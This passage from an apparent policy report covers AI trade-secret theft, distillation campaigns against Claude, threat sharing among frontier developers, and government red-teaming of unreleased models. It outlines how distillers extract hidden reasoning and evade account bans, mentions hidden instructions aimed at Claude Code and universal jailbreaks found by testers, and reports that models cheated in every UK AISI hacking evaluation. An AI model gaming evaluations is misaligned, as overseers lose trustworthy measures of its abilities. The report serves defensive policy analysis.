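On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding had faced up to ten years in prison for each count of theft. Another Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, received a longer sentence of 18 months for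 stealing a trade secret about self-driving cars (Department of Justice, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). Neither term looks like a strong deterrent when the secrets could be worth many millions of dollars.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, along with MiraclePlus, the Chinese start-up investor that had backed it, and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. The sanctions law applies to foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in the five. Sanctions can therefore put pressure on investors whom American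 courts cannot reach, though they do not recover anything already taken.

### The intrusion OpenAI did not report

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

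They may have been right about the hacker, but a company has trouble identifying an intruder alone because it sees only the attack on itself. The FBI can compare the intruder's tools and internet addresses with those in other cases, and it can demand records from companies whose services the intruder used. If it has seen the same person elsewhere, it may have reason to doubt that the intruder is the lone amateur one victim takes them for. Because the company stayed silent, other developers also received no warning.

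Google had the evidence but didn't look at it soon enough, while OpenAI knew of the intrusion but judged its importance by the harm to its own business. A company that reports a theft also bears the cost of an investigation and perhaps bad publicity, so its incentive to report is as weak as its incentive to spend on security.

Confidential reporting to the FBI would avoid most of the problems with a duty to announce every intrusion, which might help attackers and would give companies a reason not to look too hard for intrusions. It would work best if companies reported any theft of weights or important design secrets regardless of what they believed about the thief, because that is the part they are least able to check.

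### What the security agencies offer

Agencies can also help before a theft, most simply by warning a company that a foreign service is approaching engineers and describing its methods in enough detail for the company to recognise the next attempt. The White House has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

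The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, said in December 2026 that it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". Lotz (2026) published the statement in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The agency issued it during a dispute about cryptography research and gave no details of any briefings or help with vetting staff. More is known about the role of the FBI, which investigates suspects and collects evidence, as it did with Ding, and which joined the NSA in the September warning about distillation.

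Some useful warnings are classified, so a company needs people with security clearances to receive them. To grant a clearance, the government investigates a person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and in the United States the person must normally be a citizen. A developer could need only a few cleared people in security and senior management. They would also need an unclassified version of each warning to share with other staff, because otherwise the head of security might know which account to watch but be unable to tell the person who monitors it.

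Screening job applicants is a much larger task. The news site Nextgov, which covered the NSA's statement in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), also reported that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs. Amazon is a huge employer, so the figure does not show how many such applications a company like Anthropic receives. It also leaves out the attempts that Amazon missed. If Amazon's checks catch 99% of attempts, about 39 more got past, and if they catch 90%, about 430 did.

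North Korea's remote workers, who use false identities, can copy their employers' files, although American officials have generally described them as a way for the state to earn money and many may have no interest in AI secrets. Government help would be particularly useful here because the same false names, addresses and bank accounts may turn up at several employers that do not share information with each other.

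Vetting job applicants does not prevent a spy from approaching a company's chief executive. In October 2026, *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Revell, 2026) relayed a report, attributed to US officials, that Huang had met several times with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset who worked at the cloud company Megaspeed. She was allegedly under US surveillance at the time. President Trump reportedly chose to do nothing in response, according to *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target* (Shanklin, 2026).

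By early November, Nvidia was investigating the reports (MacDonald, 2026, *NVIDIA is investigating reports that CEO Jensen Huang was the target*). The Republican leaders of three House committees had asked Huang to explain his dealings with the businesswoman (TechSpot, 2026, *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang*). By December, Lotz was calling the affair a scandal. The central allegation is still a suspicion voiced by officials, and no court has confirmed it. If it is correct, the surveillance could have helped Nvidia only if someone warned the company, and a government may have diplomatic or political reasons not to do so.

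### Vetting people without driving them away

American AI developers rely heavily on researchers born abroad, including many from China, and a clumsy response to spying could harm them more than a theft would. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions for economic espionage and related offences, in February 2022 after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. Researchers who expect to be treated with suspicion can work in another country, possibly for a rival.

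Broad screening also flags many innocent people. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom would steal from it. A check that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 250 innocent people, more than 98% of the total flagged. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would do great harm for a small gain. Screening by nationality would be worse, because it would put whole groups under suspicion and miss a citizen who might steal because they needed money.

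Restricting access by role avoids much of this problem. If the company applied the same imperfect check only to the 20 people RAND would allow to copy the full weights, it would wrongly flag about one person and could investigate that case properly. It could apply the same rules to everyone in the role, wherever they were born, and leave most researchers free to work without intrusive checks.

The Ding case shows that limiting access by role is not enough, since Google already did this and Ding held one of the approved roles. A company also has to monitor what people do with their access, and perhaps require a second person's approval for unusual transfers. Monitoring conduct seems fairer than judging people by their background, and there were many warning signs in Ding's conduct: repeated uploads to a private account, undisclosed work for other companies and false badge records.

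Security clearances are harder to reconcile with open hiring. A company that required them for all its important research would shut out most foreign nationals and wait months for some of the citizens it wanted. This is a good reason to keep the number of cleared posts small. It is a weaker reason if a future model could do grave damage in the wrong hands. A smaller choice of staff might then be acceptable, at least for the few posts whose holders could copy the weights.

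Employees may distrust the intelligence agencies too, particularly if they fear that a security partnership will let the government read their messages or influence their research. Colleagues are often the first to notice something odd, such as a request to scan somebody else's badge, but they are less likely to mention it if they think they are reporting a friend to the FBI. Companies can reduce this problem by doing the monitoring themselves, telling staff what they record, and referring a case only when they have specific evidence. The agencies would then see less information and might start investigating a skilled spy later. In a case like Ding's, this would probably make little difference, because Google already had the logs and camera footage it needed.

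## Rivals sharing threat information: the Frontier Model Forum and the distillation campaigns

Google could have caught Linwei Ding much earlier from its own logs. Distillation, in which someone trains one model on the outputs of another, is harder for a single developer to detect because the copier can spread requests across thousands of accounts and several companies' services. Each company sees only part of the campaign. The leading American developers agreed in March 2025 to share threat information, and by April 2026 three of them were reportedly using that arrangement against distillation.

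### How distillation copies ability

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, as Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explained in Senate testimony. A large "teacher" model labels examples, and a smaller "student" model trains on the labels. Given a photograph, the teacher might assign a probability of 70% to a dog, 28% to a wolf and 2% to a cat. The student can learn more from these percentages than from a person's label of "dog", because they also show that this dog looks rather like a wolf.

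Customers of a commercial language model usually receive text without such probabilities, but they can still use the text for distillation. The copier collects the teacher's answers to many questions, then trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigned to the teacher's next token. If the student assigned that token 10%, the error is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the token more likely, and at 50% the error falls to about 0.7. After enough examples, the student answers much as the teacher would on the subjects covered. The student often has far fewer weights than the teacher, and the copier doesn't need access to the teacher's weights to train it.

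Answers are most useful to a copier when they include the reasoning as well as the result. Developers usually hide most of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several ways to obtain this reasoning. A copier can ask for step-by-step reasoning, submit its own reasoning for the model to correct, or ask the model to grade other answers and explain the grades. The copier can also use the grades for reinforcement learning, in which the student model attempts a task many times, the teacher model grades the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely.

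Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent distillation. If an average answer has 1,000 tokens of about four bytes each, a campaign of 150,000 answers would extract 0.6 gigabytes, about 1% of the 50 gigabytes a year that RAND suggested as a cap for a 1-terabyte model.

A distilled model usually doesn't learn the original's safeguards. Someone who wants a good programming model asks the original about programming and has no reason to collect thousands of refusals to help with weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum, distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little, if any, of the original's safety training. The copier can add its own safeguards, so the loss of protection depends on how much the copier cares about misuse.

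### What the Forum's members agreed to share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing safety information. The first formal agreement came in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* states that every member had signed, after a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections. Amazon and Meta had joined the four founders by then, so six companies take part. They may share three kinds of information:

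- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and ways of corrupting training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, with details of likely attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act with dangerous autonomy.

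The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, safety research, model testing and incident planning. For example, if OpenAI learns about a new jailbreak from Google, it may train its own model to resist the jailbreak, but it may not use the information for product improvements unrelated to safety or security.

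In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, which are biological and cyber questions that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside the Forum.

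The update did not include the number of warnings sent or an example of an attack that a warning had stopped. The Frontier Model Forum said in May that the exchange had produced "concrete safety and security improvements", but it also gave no example. Keeping the details secret is reasonable, since a list of jailbreaks would help attackers. But publishing the number of warnings sent and how often recipients acted on them would reveal little and make the scheme much easier to judge.

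Rivals can discuss jailbreaks fairly easily because the same trick often works on several models, and describing one reveals little about a company's business. Distillation is more awkward to discuss because the evidence consists of accounts, payments and patterns of use, which are commercial information, and the suspected attacker is a competitor. Under the agreement, distillation fits best as a threat, because copiers who use false accounts have no authorised access. The members designed the agreement around dangers to national security and public safety, but distillation also threatens their sales.

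### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe rewordings of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
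| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of all exchanges. Across the three campaigns, each account averaged roughly 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. Anthropic therefore had to look for patterns across accounts. It found shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and prompts that were harmless individually but arrived in tens of thousands of variations. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms.

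Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the copiers went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a supply chain behind such access, in which middlemen provide foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and sometimes recruit people in low-income countries to pass checks in person. Stricter identity checks raise the price of an account, but many people make a living by evading them.

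The MiniMax case best shows how quickly copiers can adapt. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and it did not publish the underlying logs. The attribution still seems fairly strong, at least where metadata pointed to named staff. It is less certain how many of the 16 million exchanges became training data, because resellers also serve ordinary Chinese users, and engineers at an AI company may use Claude just to help them write software.

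The possible savings explain why a company would go to this trouble. If answers again averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million of them would contain 16 billion tokens. Even at $50 per million tokens, the price Anthropic later set for its stronger model Claude Fable 5, the answers would cost $800,000, about 1% of RAND's figure for training GPT-4. This comparison understates the cost of distillation, because the copier must also pay for the questions, a capable student model and the computing power to train it.

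### How pooling exposes a campaign

Six weeks after Anthropic's accusation, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three rivals were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Some sharing must have started earlier, since Anthropic was already passing technical indicators to other developers and cloud companies in February.

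By sharing threat information, companies can detect copying that each would miss alone. Suppose a copier sends 10,000 suspicious requests to each of three providers, and each provider raises an alarm only when suspicious requests reach 15,000 above their usual level. None of the three would raise an alarm, but if they shared their data, the combined 30,000 requests would stand out.

The alarm for the combined count can be set lower than three times 15,000 because random ups and downs at different companies partly cancel out. Suppose each company's count normally varies with a standard deviation of 5,000, so that its alarm is three standard deviations above the usual level. If the variations are independent, the standard deviation of the combined count is 5,000 × √3, or about 8,700. An equally cautious alarm for the three companies together would go off at about 26,000, which is low enough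 to detect the 30,000.

The copier can respond by slowing down. Without pooling, it could take just under 15,000 answers from each provider unnoticed, for a total of just under 45,000. With pooling, it has to keep the total below 26,000, about 42% less. This reduction is worthwhile, but it would mainly delay a patient copier.

The companies would probably learn more from matching details than from adding up totals. If one company links a payment card or an unusual prompt template to a campaign, the others can immediately search for it. They could do this without exchanging customer lists by sharing hashes, which are scrambled codes that are always the same for the same input. A company that has never seen the card would then learn almost nothing about its owner.

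It helps that the Forum's six members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because they run cloud services that sell access to other developers' models, and Anthropic found distillers spreading their requests across such services. But the maker of Grok, a leading American model, is not a member, and neither are the smaller firms that offer many models through a single connection, so a distiller blocked everywhere else can move to a provider that receives no warnings.

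### The advisory of September 2026

The US government had meanwhile taken up the companies' complaint. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China* reported that the proposed responses included giving American AI companies intelligence about the campaigns and developing joint advice on how to stop them.

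On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, published a much more detailed warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also alleged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not say that it had ordered them.

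The agencies described copiers that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them, and that check the quality of the answers for signs that the provider has tampered with them. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. MiniMax allegedly used hidden instructions to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, treat itself as a MiniMax product.

The agencies recommended that American AI companies immediately:

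1. detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for instance by looking for new accounts that go straight to maximum use;
2. subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less;
3. share intelligence and match up activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access.

A company that alters its answers to suspected copiers will sometimes give innocent customers worse answers without their knowledge. Anthropic uses a more open method for Claude Fable 5. It said at the launch that when its filters flag a request as distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the service informs the user. This is fairer to honest customers, but it also lets copiers know they have been detected and still gives them answers from a very good model.

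The third recommendation goes further than the Forum's arrangement by including resellers and other companies outside the Forum. It also gives official support to the idea that rivals should compare evidence, though that support does not amount to legal protection.

Some of the agencies' claims need careful reading. They wrote that DeepSeek had distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of the DeepSeek models, but those two American models were still released after the period the agencies gave. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

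The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. By volume this looks doubtful, since DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. But a small set of excellent worked answers late in training can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text. The figures are therefore compatible with distillation being important, though they do not show that the Chinese models would have been poor without it.

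### How the companies and Beijing replied

None of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation by saying that V3 used data gathered from the web and that the company had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. This does not rule out that the web data contained ChatGPT answers posted by other people.

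The Chinese government replied the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest answer in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said that the allegations had no factual or legal basis, that developers everywhere use distillation, and that American companies had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

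China's Ministry of Commerce had made a more specific argument in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) pointed to the extremely short interval between the two releases. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released K3 37 days later, on 16 July. Fable 5 was unavailable for part of that time.

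This is a reasonable point about most of K3's training. According to PC Watch's *好調の中国AI「Kimi K3」に米政府が待った、Fable蒸留の疑い* (2026), a Japanese news report, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot must have started training a model of that size well before Fable 5 went on sale. But the timing does not rule out distillation in the last stages of training, when developers commonly refine a model on worked examples. MiniMax had needed only a day to redirect its requests to a new Claude model.

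### Copying after the sharing began

If the agencies are right about Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, copying continued after the rivals had started to cooperate. Bloomberg reported the sharing on 6 April 2026, before either model was public. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) is dated 23 April, and outside developers got API access a day later. Fable 5 was released on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

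*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises the allegation that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. Moonshot allegedly took a significant amount of data from Fable 5, even though Anthropic had launched it with a filter against distillation. Anthropic also required business customers to let it keep their Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

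Sharing information therefore did not prevent the copying of new models, but it may have reduced the copying by keeping the campaigns smaller or helping the companies close accounts sooner. Better detection may also have made the problem look worse by revealing campaigns that would have gone unseen a year earlier. No one has published the figures needed to distinguish these possibilities.

The Forum could report how many accounts its members closed because of another member's warning, and how long it took from the first company's detection to the last company's block. The price of resold access would also be a useful measure, because it should rise if accounts are becoming harder to keep open. Speed probably matters most, because a company cannot take back the answers it sent before closing an account.

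IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that industry defences are necessary but insufficient, and that the government should step in. The evidence from GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 supports the claim about industry defences better than the case for government action. Government intelligence might identify the people behind a reseller, and sanctions might make a campaign more expensive for its sponsor, but the agencies have not shown that either would stop the resale of accounts.

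### Antitrust and liability

The main official guidance on how American antitrust law applies to sharing cybersecurity information dates from 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said such sharing was unlikely to break the law. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, points out that the guidance made an exception for information that reveals important business details or affects prices. The paper says this exception has made AI companies cautious, since evidence of distillation may include a lot of user data.

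A warning that a payment card belongs to a fraud network seems close to what the 2014 guidance was written to cover. Sharing a list of a company's largest customers, with how much each one uses and pays, would be far riskier. A joint decision to refuse someone service would also be far riskier, because competitors that agree not to deal with a third party may be organising a boycott. The companies can reduce the boycott risk if each decides for itself what to do with the account after receiving a warning. This is somewhat slower, and a copier might find one company more lenient than the others.

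FDD wants the two agencies to issue new guidance on distillation. This would be an easy improvement. Officials could list which details companies may safely share and which they should withhold, so lawyers would no longer have to work this out from a document written long before anyone sold access to a large language model.

A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that share information about cyber threats with the government or one another. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* lists an antitrust exemption and protection for legally privileged material among its provisions, and the Act also limits companies' liability. (Lawyers call it CISA 2015, but it is not the law that created the agency CISA.)

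It is unclear how far the Act covers distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. A person who subscribes under a real name and trains a model on the answers might fall within that exception. Someone who runs thousands of false accounts and evades blocks has done more than break a contract, so companies have a stronger case for sharing evidence about the large campaigns. FDD recommends that Congress amend the Act to cover AI companies' cooperation explicitly.

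The Act has also become unreliable. It expired on 30 September 2025, and in February 2026 Congress renewed it retroactively to 30 September 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), a law firm's analysis, noted that repeated short renewals and occasional lapses make it hard for companies to plan. The next renewal was shorter. Bright Defense's *CISA 2015 Faces September 30 Expiration* reported that the Senate passed a spending package with a brief extension by 90 votes to 6. Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, reported that the House had approved an extension to 11 December 2026.

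Progress on a government-run channel has also been slow. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed an information-sharing centre for AI under the Department of Homeland Security. FDD reports that by February 2026 a senior CISA official could not give a timeline for setting it up.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary sharing should not automatically trigger a duty to report to a regulator, because companies would share less if it did. They probably would, though the position also serves their interests. A law could protect routine exchanges about suspicious accounts and still require a company to report a serious theft, even one it had already told its rivals about.

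### Ordinary practice, or theft?

The Chinese government is right that distillation is common. Toner told the Senate that AI companies now often use it to create training data, and that people largely accept it in research as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

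The difference is that Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models and allows others to build on them, whereas Anthropic forbids its customers to train competing models on Claude and does not sell to Chinese companies at all. The use of 20,000 fake accounts is also some evidence that the company believed it was doing something wrong, although a company that simply could not buy access under its own name might use them too.

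Breaking a contract is not quite the same as stealing. In its coverage of Anthropic's February accusation, Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. American copyright law protects works by human authors, so a developer may struggle to claim copyright in text that its model wrote. The American companies' own record also weakens their moral position. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that they face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations that accuse them of training on protected work without permission.

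Critics see the alliance mainly as a defence of market position. Chinese state media called the April cooperation a sign of American "anxiety", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026), and the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of protecting a monopoly. Neither is a neutral observer, but American developers do have a commercial motive. By Fortune's figures, K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and Fable 5 costs $50. Making cheap imitations harder to build would let American developers keep their prices higher for longer.

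The targets of the campaigns fit both explanations. Coding and tool use, which Anthropic saw targeted most often, are valuable products, and a model that is very good at them may also be good at breaking into computers. Anthropic reported no campaign aimed at weapons knowledge. The security case would be strongest if tests showed that a distilled model helped attackers substantially more than the models they could already download lawfully. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, distillation mostly reduces the United States' already narrowing lead, which is a serious concern for export controls but a separate problem from misuse.

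The Forum could make the charge of protectionism less persuasive by limiting its exchanges to evidence of fraud and evasion, such as false identities, linked accounts and attempts to get round a ban. It could then treat American and Chinese start-ups that behaved this way the same. The companies would not share information about honest customers who had only built a cheaper product.

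## Government testing of unreleased models: CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test the leading American developers' models for weaknesses, if possible before the public can use them. This happens earlier than the warnings shared by members of the Frontier Model Forum, who can alert one another to an attack once one of them has seen it. Neither office can demand a model from a company, so both depend on developers' consent. This arrangement has given them detailed knowledge of some companies' safeguards but no say over whether a model is released.

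### From two American agreements to five

The UK government set up its institute in 2023 to study the most advanced models, so that progress in AI would not surprise the country. By February 2024, UK AISI had begun testing models before release. That April, it agreed with its new American counterpart to run joint tests and share access to models.

The American office, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed its first agreements with developers on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the office access to their major new models before and after release. The office planned to work with the British institute on feedback to the companies. The two offices published results from joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's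 o1 in December.

Both offices dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025 but kept testing models. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which makes Grok and had not joined the Forum. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The British institute announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day. It had expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

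### How a test works

The developer first decides what access to give. Testers need at least an account that lets them question the model before customers can. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave much more. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave testers prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. Anthropic gave testers documents on the design and known weaknesses of its safeguards, along with the live scores its filters assigned to each attempt, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

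Developers often give testers a version of the model with reduced safeguards, or none, because a refusal does not show what the model could have done. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 questions about weapons. Testers learn that its safeguards usually work, but little about what it could answer without them. If an unguarded version then answers 80 of the 100 correctly, they learn how much depends on the safeguards, and what someone who stole the model and removed them would gain. Anthropic adds that testers can develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to progressively stronger safeguards, which is quicker than starting with the full defences.

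The testers then measure dangerous abilities, mainly in hacking, biology and chemistry. In the simpler hacking tests, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. In longer ones, it must attack a simulated network from start to finish. In biology, testers check whether the model can write a workable laboratory procedure and help troubleshoot experiments. UK AISI found that by December 2025 the best systems were up to 90% better than human experts at this troubleshooting.

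These measurements are less exact than they look. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that a model's measured ability depends on how much computing power testers let it use, and that models had cheated in all of the institute's hacking evaluations. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 attempts, a tester who runs 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

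Testing whether a model helps with weapons can require secret knowledge, so CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Work with government experts can also produce safeguards, such as the filter for nuclear misuse that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Anthropic now runs the filter on Claude's traffic and planned to share it with the Forum.

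Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer, which reproduces the problem and changes the safeguards before the testers attack again. OpenAI's engineers met the British team about once a week in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic kept daily channels open at critical times. The governments also learn from the tests how capable the models are, which for UK AISI is half the purpose of the work.

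### The weaknesses found in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of this work on 12 September 2025. CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a different kind of attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computer for that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

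OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. CAISI had seen the product early, but it made these attacks on the released version, which customers were already using. Testing before release would have been even better, though the case is also a good reason to keep testing after launch.

The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, some to better enforcement of OpenAI's rules, and some to further training of its filters. At the end of this period, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on a whole class of requests. But finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

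Anthropic let both governments test several versions of the filters protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Their testers found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic could repair most of them one by one. A more serious universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards, because a narrow repair would not have stopped similar attacks.

These accounts of success come from the companies themselves, and CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* drew heavily on them. The governments confirm the outline. NIST credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements", and UK AISI counted dozens of vulnerabilities in its biological tests with the two companies. Nobody published success rates before and after the repairs, so the size of the improvement is unclear. It seems fairly certain that security did improve, since companies have little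 reason to invent embarrassing flaws in their own products.

### Safeguards in 2026: harder to break, but still breakable

The UK AI Security Institute's first report on trends, in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of harmful request, the institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later model. This result comes from only two models and does not describe the whole industry. The UK government noted that protection varied between companies and that testers had found a way past every system.

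OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. This is weaker evidence of a repair than the 2025 work, in which attacks and fixes alternated for months.

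British testers also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before its launch, according to an OpenAI statement relayed by Penligent, a cybersecurity vendor. OpenAI dealt with the specific attacks they reported, but the testers expected further work to turn up similar ones.

RAND assumes that even its weakest class of attacker has a few days, which is much longer than six hours, but such a person would lack the testers' skill and perhaps their inside knowledge. Skill may also become less of a barrier, because in February 2026 the British institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Safeguards still make misuse slower and easier to notice, but a developer whose model could do very serious harm should not rely on them alone.

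### The risk in the test itself

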